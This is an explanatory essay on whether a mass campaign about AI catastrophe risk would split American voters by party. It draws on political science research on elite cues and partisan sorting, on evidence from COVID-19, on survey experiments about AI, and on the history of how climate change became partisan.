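# Partisan sorting as a cost of mass mobilization on AI risk

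## Why might a mass campaign on AI risk backfire?

Some researchers and policymakers believe that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, meaning very large harm, up to and including the loss of human control over the technology. A country that restrained only its own companies would still face systems built elsewhere, so many of these people want states to agree on limits together. They disagree about how to bring governments to that point. One camp favours mass mobilization: campaigning that seeks the visible support of large numbers of ordinary people through protest, membership, petitions or votes. PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to work on the most advanced systems, already organises protests in Britain and the United States. The other camp fears that a mass campaign would make AI risk the cause of one American party, as happened with climate change, and that other states would then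 put less trust in what the United States promised. That fear rests on four claims:

1. A mass campaign raises the salience of AI risk, which is the weight the issue carries in voters' minds when they judge politicians.
2. Salience draws the parties into opposing positions.
3. Voters follow the party they already support.
4. A divided country cannot make promises that other states trust, because the next election may bring in a government that breaks them.

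Each claim depends on the ones above it, so good evidence for one is not enough to support the whole argument. For illustration, if each claim had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four held would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Even a 24% chance of losing an agreement on a catastrophic danger may be too high.

### Sorting, polarization and salience

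Salience is separate from opinion. A voter can favour strict rules for AI companies and still choose a candidate based on the cost of rent. AI has low salience for that voter, however firm their opinion is.

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that shows voters which position their side takes. The president gives the most prominent ones in American politics. Noble argues that when members of Congress tie a policy to the president, they heighten the conflict over it and draw in people with strong partisan views who had paid no attention.

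Partisan sorting occurs when supporters of each party come to hold that party's position, whether or not national opinion changes. Suppose two parties are of equal size and 60% of each party's supporters are concerned about an AI catastrophe. If concern then rises to 80% in Party A and falls to 40% in Party B, the national figure stays at 60% (½ × 80% + ½ × 40%), but the gap between the parties grows from zero to 40 points.

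| | Party A concerned | Party B concerned | Whole country | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Sorting only | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Change of opinion only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Both at once | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |

Sorting can even happen without anyone changing their mind about AI risk. Suppose two parties have 100 supporters each, and 60 in each party are concerned. If 20 concerned people move from Party B to Party A and 20 unconcerned people move the other way, Party A ends up with 80 concerned supporters and Party B with 40. The result would be the same if nobody switched parties but 20 people in Party A became concerned and 20 in Party B stopped being concerned. A single poll cannot show which of these happened, but people are following their party only in the second case.

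For an international agreement on AI, the level of concern within each party matters more than the national level. If 60% of each party's supporters are worried about AI risk, either party's leader can defend the agreement to a majority of their own supporters. If concern rises to 80% in Party A but falls to 40% in Party B, Party B's leader may gain by attacking the agreement because most of the party's supporters are unconcerned, even though the country as a whole is no less worried than before.

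Polarization is a wide gap between the parties' positions, among politicians (elite polarization) or voters (mass polarization). Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters as people. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measured it partly by asking Americans whether they would want to stop spending time with a friend who turned out to support the other party. Dislike and disagreement can change independently. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), partisans discussed policy with AI chatbots, and those whose chatbot was from the other side but unexpectedly agreed with them felt warmer toward that side afterwards, though their own views on the issue did not shift.

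### Who has made the argument

The best-known objection to a mass campaign is only partly about parties. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay from September 2025, Anton Leicht argues that people join a movement for a simple demand and resent leaders who change it, but AI safety policy has to keep changing as researchers learn which rules would help. He gives the example of a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around a fixed limit on the computation used in training, whose central demand would by now be unworkable. Such a movement would also lack a measure of progress as visible as road deaths, which let road-safety campaigners move from seat belts to speed limits while keeping the same goal. Leicht expects more popular related causes, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to large companies, to take the movement over.

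Leicht also raises two objections about reputation. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks public opposition helped because senators believed it was genuine. If safety funders had built that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. He also expects protesters' excesses to damage the credibility of the experts who now get a hearing. He prefers narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

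Takeover by other causes can make a movement look partisan if most of the new grievances come from one side. Leicht does not develop the point in that essay. In 2021 the politics newsletter Slow Boring gave a fuller account of why attention itself might divide the parties. It set out the "Secret Congress" hypothesis, that Congress passes bipartisan laws because few people are watching. Voters credit the president for popular, well-known bills, so members of the other party have a reason to block them. They don't have that reason to block an obscure bill, because voters aren't paying attention. The newsletter cites the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that presidential leadership on an issue tends to push the parties in Congress further apart, and it concludes that advocates do better by briefing staff than by building mass membership groups.

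Posts on AI safety forums apply this worry to AI. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* calls bipartisanship an "unstable equilibrium" and points to American climate politics, where, on its account, the industries that stood to lose from climate policy spent decades labelling the issue left-wing. In this account, industry divides the parties, and undisciplined activists make that easier by taking up unrelated causes in public. This mechanism differs from the one in Slow Boring because it implies that an industry with enough at stake might divide the parties with or without a mass campaign. *The current AI strategic landscape* supports a movement that engages everyone, but also describes AI as "almost inevitably" becoming a contest of left against right.

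Leicht came closer to describing the full chain in a later essay, *Seductive Salience*. Once an aspect of AI becomes salient, he argues, policy on it follows the public mood about the economy or large companies rather than the merits of the policy. He accepts this for some questions, such as redistribution after job losses, on which nothing will pass without public pressure. But he wants to keep international treaties and safety rules for the most advanced systems away from public attention, because a version of either that is only roughly right could do more harm than good. He cites as a warning the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a pause. Leicht thinks that their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, that safety advocates hastened the turn, and that the resulting bill is incoherent and has almost no chance of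 passing.

### The case for public pressure

Without public pressure, governments have little reason to constrain a rich and powerful industry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in an AI policy publication, reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees with money from venture capitalists and AI executives, had declared more than $75 million in donations and claimed $140 million. Safety advocates cannot match the industry's money or access, but they might have voters. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. If people who worry about catastrophe do not organise, the law will reflect other people's concerns.

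Quiet advocacy has weaknesses too. An earlier article, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, lists its achievements: President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the British institute that tests advanced models, and safety provisions in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Policies won by persuading officials had few outside defenders once those officials were replaced. Alfour (2026) also argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks advocates have mistaken a failure to inform people for a failure to persuade them.

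Even radical protest may help a cause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. She said the public disliked the tactic, but home insulation became a prominent issue and moderate groups then won policy changes. But Leicht argues that moderates gain only when the public sees them as separate from the radicals, which he thinks is unlikely where the same funders support both.

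The moratorium vote does not clearly support either side. Advocates of mobilization can cite it as a case of public opposition defeating an industry priority. Leicht agrees that salience is good at blocking proposals but doubts that it can produce a precise law, since the coalition against the moratorium never agreed on what it wanted instead. He answers the objection that companies will refuse any compromise by arguing that the prospect of a populist backlash gives them a reason to settle early. But his strategy then depends on companies believing that the backlash could come, which requires someone to make the threat credible.

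The disagreement over mass mobilization is partly about how bad things are now. Leicht says that raising salience increases variance, making both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Someone who expects quiet negotiation to yield decent rules should avoid that gamble, but someone who expects catastrophe on the present course has much less to lose. Polling can't settle which expectation is right. Some people who want a movement also worry about partisanship. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that his group must avoid the polarization of climate politics "at all costs", though whether a campaign can be designed to do so is a separate question.

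### What would count against each claim

All four claims are empirical. The claim that a campaign raises salience would be wrong if voters gave AI no more weight after large campaigns, or if its weight rose just as fast where nobody campaigned. There is some reason to doubt it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. A summary of their study, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Transformer estimated that the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. If salience comes from layoffs and data centres instead, a campaign about catastrophe adds little to the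 danger of partisan sorting, but it might also achieve little.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that gives similar but qualified evidence. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy shortly before the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or no statement, and then offered them a choice of petitions. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points, and those still willing to sign leaned more toward the balanced petition. A follow-up about two months later found no remaining effect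 on policy preferences.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI lowers both mobilization and polarization. However, they define polarization as support for the optimistic and pessimistic petitions relative to the balanced one, not as a gap between parties. The statements in the experiment were about jobs, not catastrophe. They also carried no party label, so the experiment leaves out the elite cues that the argument about sorting depends on. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

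An issue that drew heavy attention without dividing the parties would be strong evidence against the claim that salience divides them. *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, a critique of Secret Congress in the student publication Brown Political Review, gives the example of the 2021 infrastructure law, which passed the Senate with votes from both parties amid heavy coverage. It suggests that quiet bills may pass because they were uncontroversial to begin with. This has some support from Mary Layton Atkinson, who finds, in research described by the Niskanen Center, that journalists concentrate on bills that already involve partisan conflict. If so, conflict produces some of the attention, and a simple comparison of famous and obscure bills exaggerates the harm that attention does. Curry and Lee (2026) also find that the laws Congress enacts typically have broad bipartisan support, even in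 a polarized period. On AI itself, Leicht told ChinaTalk, in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that the populist wings of both parties have taken it up as a symbol. That could split each party internally without pushing the two parties further apart.

To test the claim that voters follow their parties, researchers need to interview the same people before and after party leaders take a position. The claim would be wrong if voters ignored the leaders, if voters changed their views before the leaders did, or if the gap between the parties' voters opened mainly because people switched parties.

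The claim that partisan division makes a country's international promises less credible would be doubtful if divided countries kept their promises as reliably as united ones, or if foreign governments bargained with both on the same terms. Broken promises by united countries would not refute it, but they would show that agreement at home does not guarantee that a promise will be kept. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* describes one way division could do damage, in which presidents who cannot win votes from the other party act alone and courts then strike down what they have done. A successor can also undo it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. But that order was a domestic measure, not a promise to other states, and Trump revoked it before there was a mass movement on AI safety that could have contributed to the reversal.

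## How does a new issue come to divide voters by party?

In the usual political science account, the division starts with politicians or interest groups, who take opposing positions on a question that few voters have thought about. Journalists report the dispute as one between Democrats and Republicans. People who follow politics closely learn which position belongs to their side and adopt it. As the issue becomes more prominent, less attentive supporters hear the same message and follow. On AI, this might begin when a president attacks licences for advanced models as a gift to foreign rivals and an opposition leader defends them. Few voters have a settled view of licences, so many might judge them by their view of the president, which for most is already settled.

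John Zaller gave this account its best-known form in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. Those who pay attention to politics take in more of what leaders say. People reject messages that clash with their values or loyalties only when they know enough to notice the clash, which a party label makes easier. The most attentive voters on each side should therefore move toward the shared position when leaders of both parties agree, and move furthest apart when leaders disagree.

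Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders backed the war, support rose with political awareness among both liberals and conservatives. By 1970 leaders had split over the war, and the most aware liberals and conservatives had split from each other too. The surveys he used interviewed different people each time, so they could not show that any individual changed their mind after hearing a leader.

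News coverage also has an effect that Zaller's model leaves out. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that people who read about a deeply divided public react against the division by moderating their own positions, but come to dislike the other party more. That dislike could still make later sorting easier, since it gives people another reason to reject whatever the other party proposes.

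### Do voters change their views or their party?

Edward Carmines and James Stimson traced how racial policy came to divide voters by party in *Issue Evolution* (1989), using votes in Congress and national opinion surveys. The parties in Congress began to separate on civil rights after the 1958 elections brought in a group of liberal northern Democrats. The separation became plain in 1964, when the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Differences between Democratic and Republican voters followed. Carmines and Stimson stressed that such cases are rare, because most new issues fade without changing the parties.

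Eric Schickler disputes their timing in *Racial Realignment* (2016). Polls and state party platforms from the 1930s and 1940s show northern Democrats moving toward civil rights well before their national leaders did. In his account, black voters, unions and local activists pushed the leaders. This is a different route to the partisan division that critics of mass mobilization fear, because a movement that gains a base inside one party can divide the parties even if national leaders would prefer to avoid the issue.

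In *The Partisan Sort* (2009), Matthew Levendusky used surveys from the 1970s and 1990s that interviewed the same people repeatedly. He found that people who resolved a mismatch between their ideology and their party more often changed their ideology than their party. However, Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman found in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?* (2006) that people who thought an issue important and knew where the parties stood on it tended to change party to fit their view, while others tended to change their view to fit their party. A campaign that made AI risk more salient could therefore lead some people to change party and others to change their view.

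In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz tested whether voters choose politicians who share their views or adopt the views of politicians they already support. He checked whether people's views on an issue before it became prominent predicted later changes in their vote. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush's proposal to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions drew heavy attention. Few people who already liked the idea moved toward Bush. Instead, as voters learned where the candidates stood, they adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz found much the same in most of his other cases, though voters did judge leaders on performance, especially on the economy.

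His result supports the fear that mobilization will sort voters by party, but it also suggests that attention to a policy may win that policy few votes. His method would miss a voter who had cared about Social Security for years and had long ago picked a party for that reason, because that voter would show no change during the campaign.

### Experiments with party labels

Experiments randomly assign which party's name goes on a proposal, so they can rule out an event that moved leaders and voters together, which even repeated interviews cannot do. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes an early experiment from 2003, in which liberal and conservative students read about either a generous or a stringent welfare policy. Some read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and others read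 the reverse. Whether the policy was generous or stringent, liberals favoured it when told that most Democrats supported it, and conservatives favoured it when told that most Republicans did.

Van Boven and his co-authors ran their own experiment in 2014 on a national panel of 1,056 people. Respondents read about either a cap on total carbon emissions with tradable permits or a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes. They also read that one party in the House had proposed the policy and the other opposed it. They then rated their support from −3 to +3.

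| Average support | Democrats propose | Republicans propose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic respondents | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republican respondents | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Gap between them | 1.52 | 0.18 |

The party label moved support by 0.60 points among Democrats and 0.74 among Republicans, while the choice between the two policies moved average support by only 0.33. Willingness to act also varied with the label. 43% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans would email their representative in support of a Democratic proposal, compared with 30% of each party for a Republican one.

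Respondents also overestimated how partisan others would be. They guessed that the average Republican would rate a Democratic proposal at −0.82, when the true figure was −0.07. Van Boven and colleagues argue that partisans conform to partly imaginary opposition within their own party. This claim is weaker than the rest of their case because the experiment did not vary the guesses independently of the labels. Respondents may instead have assumed that others agreed with them.

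Every respondent in that experiment saw one party in favour and the other against, which makes it impossible to separate loyalty to one party from hostility to the other. Ma and Miles (2025) come closer to separating the two in their experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement, which resembles an AI treaty more than a domestic tax does. In both experiments, respondents were significantly less supportive when they learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

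Voters do not always put party labels above arguments. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), using offshore drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. They varied how strong each side's arguments were and whether respondents read that the parties were close together or far apart. Respondents who read that the parties were close moved toward the side with the stronger argument, even if they knew which party backed it. Those who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when its argument was weak, and were more confident in their opinions. John Bullock found in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) that people who received detailed information about a health policy responded to its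 content at least as much as to the parties' positions. Party labels probably influence voters most on issues they know little else about, and rules for advanced AI models are technical enough to be one of those issues.

### COVID-19

Racial policy took decades to divide the parties' voters, but the pandemic did so within months. At the start of 2020, neither American party had a position on closing schools or wearing masks. *Elusive Consensus* (2020), by Jon Green and colleagues, found that from January to March, Democrats in Congress tweeted about the disease more often and stressed public health, while Republicans emphasized China and businesses more. In late March, Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans and found that Democrats and Republicans already differed in their health precautions and the policies they wanted.

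Political scientists distinguish valence issues, on which the parties want the same thing and compete over who can deliver it, from position issues, on which they want different things. The COVID-19 pandemic looked like a valence issue because nobody favoured more deaths, but the parties soon divided over position issues such as closures and masks. Similarly, the parties could still divide over an AI treaty or licensing rule even though none of them favours an AI catastrophe.

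Leaders' cues were not the only possible cause. The virus struck large cities early, and those cities are mostly Democratic. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports that partisan differences over vaccines had also grown substantially during the 2010s, and researchers still dispute whether cues or different ways of processing information produced them. Eric Merkley and colleagues, in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), found no Canadian members of parliament playing down the threat in the first weeks, and little difference between the parties' supporters in how seriously they took it. Canada and the United States differ in many other ways, but Zaller's model would predict this contrast.

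### What experiments on AI show

An experiment on AI could copy the one on carbon pricing by describing a treaty or a safety law, attaching a party's name to it at random, and asking people for their views. Such experiments are hard to find, but *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes close. It told some respondents about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, then asked, among other things, whether governments should temporarily halt the development of powerful AI. It attached the party label to the candidates, not to the halt, so it cannot show whether Republican voters would reject a halt because Democrats had proposed it.

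In another experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief that each held on economic policy (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the respondent's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the warning argued back more. If scientists who warn about AI came to be seen as favouring Democrats, their warnings might similarly lose some of their force among Republicans.

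In a large experiment by Battiston and colleagues, participants read statements about automation and AI from a fictitious politician with no party label. The statements' effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and right. The statements also tended to move people away from their existing beliefs, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had been optimistic. Messages without a party label therefore seem not to push the two sides further apart, at least on jobs.

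*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in Public Opinion Quarterly in 2026, is gloomier, though it relies on a survey. It concludes that beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI already divide voters along existing party lines, and that politicians could easily exploit them. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three co-authors surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about these beliefs and grouped them by the pattern of their answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, dates the survey to November 2023 and names the four groups: people who expect AI to assist workers, people who expect it to replace them, sceptics and the undecided. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt.

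Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, adds that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views on new technology. A single survey cannot establish that, because the same pattern would appear if people's views came from their jobs or their values. According to Magistro, people who expect AI to replace workers are more likely to support immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. These policies don't fit neatly into one party's programme. Republicans are the usual advocates of immigration restrictions, while Democrats are more comfortable with new taxes on business, so either party could court these voters.

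### Sorting without cues

Voters may not need a leader to tell them what to think. Someone who distrusts government regulation may dislike AI regulation no matter who proposes it, and someone whose job is at risk may want AI slowed down. If so, voters would still divide by party even if politicians stayed away from the issue.

The best evidence for the role of values comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) drew on surveys from 2022 and 2023, when the national parties had said little about AI. Republican officials were already less supportive than Democratic officials of AI regulation in general, and of specific measures such as audits of hiring software for bias and taxes on companies that use robots. However, officials know their party's general position on regulation and could apply it to AI without a new cue from the party, which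 many ordinary voters could not do.

It is less clear from interests alone which party would turn against AI. *The Politics of AI*, a study of American workers, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference is not statistically significant after accounting for education. Democrats also work in occupations more exposed to AI, which could make them keener on a tool they use or more afraid of losing their jobs to it.

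Neither values nor occupations can easily explain a rapid change. Democrats and Republicans held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had turned against the companies and Republicans had warmed to them, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). In between, a new president who embraced the industry took office. Cues from party leaders fit that sequence well, but voters may also have reacted directly to what the companies did. The parties also diverged over the companies, not over AI in general. In June 2025, equal shares of both parties were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

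The carbon-pricing experiment suggests that values can incline each party's supporters toward different views, and that leaders then strongly influence how far apart those views end up. Averaged over both labels, Democrats rated the policies at 1.15 and Republicans at 0.30. The labels in the experiment did not create that 0.85-point difference, although years of earlier cues may have. But whether the gap was very wide or almost closed depended on the label.

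Researchers cannot yet run a test like Lenz's for AI. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* notes that no existing dataset follows these beliefs over time. The foundation is funding four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, but they cover AI at work, not AI catastrophe.

### When does an issue stay unsorted?

Agreement among party leaders is the most obvious protection against a partisan split, as in Canada in early 2020. Open disagreement within each party may also work. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook tested support for an energy law and found that backing from some members of each party changed how much people relied on party loyalty in their reasoning, while consensus between the parties did not. Explicitly asking people to form an accurate opinion also made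 a difference, but a campaign would struggle to do that with millions of voters.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, give one reason a mixture of supporters might help. When opinions do not line up with group membership, there are more "surprising validators", people whose support for a position carries weight because nobody expects it from their side. This benefit may need constant renewal. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a chatbot that spoke for the other party but agreed with the respondent reduced the perceived distance between the parties on the issue by about 19%, but the effect had disappeared a month later.

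An issue also stays unsorted while voters do not know where the parties stand. Quiet advocacy relies on this protection, but advocates do not control it, since a company, a president or an accident can draw attention to AI at any time.

Firm convictions are harder to change, because people who hold them may leave their party before they change their minds. Few people seem to have such convictions about AI. When Battiston and colleagues asked people in three countries how automation and AI were changing jobs, 30% of the answers amounted to "don't know". Only 24% of respondents correctly said that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

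## How did climate change become a partisan issue in the United States?

Climate change did not at first divide American voters by party. President Ronald Reagan, who wanted less regulation of business, supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. His administration also did much to create the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush backed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which was so uncontroversial that the Senate approved it without recording individual votes. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* cites surveys in which more than 70% of each party's supporters once took a pro-environment position. The gap between the parties narrowed during the 1980s, and Republicans turned away from environmentalism only after 1990.

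Votes in Congress show how far the parties have moved since then.

| Year | Measure | Vote | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Montreal Protocol | Senate, 83–0 | Unanimous |
| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Senate, no individual votes recorded | Broad |
| 1997 | Byrd-Hagel resolution, opposing a treaty that exempted developing countries | Senate, 95–0 | Unanimous |
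| 2003 | McCain-Lieberman bill to cap emissions | Senate, 43–55 | Six in favour |
| 2009 | Waxman-Markey bill to cap emissions | House, 219–212 | Eight in favour |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, with large subsidies for clean energy | Senate, 51–50 | None |

In 1997 the parties were still united, but in opposition to the climate treaty then under negotiation. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote a resolution opposing any agreement that limited emissions in developed countries without limiting them in developing ones. Five months later, Vice President Al Gore flew to Japan to rescue the negotiations, and the resulting Kyoto Protocol set limits only for developed countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

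Voters began to divide by party during the same dispute. That autumn the Clinton administration ran a publicity campaign for a climate treaty, and conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after these campaigns and found that public awareness of the issue had grown. Overall opinion had hardly changed, but strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

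The gap then grew for two decades. In Gallup polls, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. Pew reported in 2023 that 78% of Democrats called climate change a major threat to the country, up from 58% a decade earlier, while the Republican figure barely changed, from 22% to 23%. That gap widened from 36 to 55 points because Democrats became more worried. Republicans had become more sceptical mainly in earlier years, so an explanation of the whole period has to account for changes in both parties.

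### Did industry create the division?

The best-known explanation is that companies paid to spread doubt about climate science. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks, some of them funded by the industry, hired sceptical scientists and published their work. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that this campaign misled the public, with unintended help from journalists who quoted both sides as if they were equally credible.

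The timing partly fits. A major conservative think tank first published material sceptical of climate change in 1991, but such publications became common only in 1996 and 1997, just before voters split over Kyoto. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, congressional committees invited about as many sceptics as conventional climate scientists to testify.

Merkley and Stecula doubt that the campaign reached voters through the news. They found that between 1984 and 2014, no more than 25% of news articles about climate change featured people or groups who denied it. Almost 45% of coverage stressed scientific uncertainty during the Kyoto debate, but only about 10% did by 2014. The gap between the parties kept growing as that share fell. Doubt in the news could therefore have helped start the division, since it was most common when voters first separated, but it doesn't easily explain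 why the division continued.

Industry could also have influenced voters indirectly, by changing what Republican politicians said. The Breakthrough Institute essay accepts that the campaign may have had an important effect on Republican officeholders. If so, industry money worked partly through leaders' cues to voters, and news coverage of sceptics is a poor measure of its effect.

### Which party's leaders moved voters?

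Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, which scientists accept but many conservatives doubt. News exposure was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which politicians argued about much less. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should have made little difference to their views on either subject.

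Tesler found that in the 1990s, before journalists presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. John Zaller's model would predict the later reversal, because attentive people are the first to learn their party's position. Tesler also found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics significantly predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. His survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less sceptical about man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it.

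*Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism* (Meyer 2018) used close elections for governor to test whether leaders change voters' beliefs about global warming. States where a Republican narrowly won should closely resemble states where one narrowly lost, apart from who governs them. Republican residents were about 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming if the Republican had won. Meyer found no such effect on Democratic residents.

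In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) put more weight on Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 polls into a single measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They used software to count messages from each party's leaders in the news, along with other possible influences on opinion, and checked whether scepticism rose and fell with the messages and which changed first. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with party leaders' messages, especially those of Democrats. Changes in Democratic messages also tended to come before changes in Republican scepticism, as one would expect if Republicans were reacting against them.

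Republican voters heard a lot from Democrats about climate change. At times in the 2000s and 2010s, Democratic leaders appeared in more than half of news stories on the subject, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republican leaders became less visible after 2001, eventually appearing in fewer than 10% of stories, and their messages were mixed. Fewer than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on climate science under President George W. Bush, but more than 40% opposed either the science or climate action in President Barack Obama's second term. After Gore released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, he became the public figure most associated with the issue, and in 2007 he appeared in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change.

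Merkley and Stecula's statistics alone cannot prove that Democratic messages caused the scepticism. Their quarterly series has only 56 points, and in the late 2000s Democrats began talking more about climate change around the same time that the economy collapsed and Obama became president. For stronger evidence of causation, they ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more sceptical views. This shows that Democratic messages can make Republicans more sceptical, but not how much of the national change they explain.

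Meyer found that Republicans were more sceptical under Republican governors than under Democratic ones. If they were only reacting against the other party, we would expect the opposite. But Gore attracted more national attention than governors do, so he may have provoked a much stronger reaction. A count of politicians' messages also leaves out television presenters, and Merkley and Stecula acknowledge that Fox News was far more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the science. The evidence that leaders' cues mattered is stronger than the evidence about which party's leaders mattered more.

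If Republican voters mainly follow Republican leaders, a campaign on AI risk can keep them by keeping those leaders supportive or at least quiet. If prominent Democrats drive those voters away, the campaign could lose them even while Republican leaders say little, because most of the politicians who speak for it on television are Democrats.

### Alliances and costs

In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, traces the division to choices about allies. He describes how environmentalists and climate scientists worked closely with Al Gore from the 1980s, when he led congressional hearings against cuts to climate research. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won endorsements from groups such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party contests. Environmentalists did not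 make a serious effort to find an equally prominent Republican ally. Meanwhile, fossil fuel companies found allies in conservative think tanks, most of which had no public position on climate change until the mid-1990s.

Heninger argues that different choices could have prevented the partisan division. In AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, he points out that American environmentalism is more partisan than most other American issues, more partisan than environmentalism abroad, and more partisan than it was in earlier decades. A general preference for small government cannot easily explain this, because Reagan had that preference and still signed an environmental treaty.

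Heninger's comparisons show that the division was not inevitable, but they do not show that environmentalists could have prevented it. Oil production was concentrated in Republican-leaning states, and Republicans were already the party closer to business. Companies might have won the party's support even if environmentalists had sought it. Heninger blames the companies and think tanks more than the activists, and is unsure whether the think tanks led Republicans in Congress or followed them.

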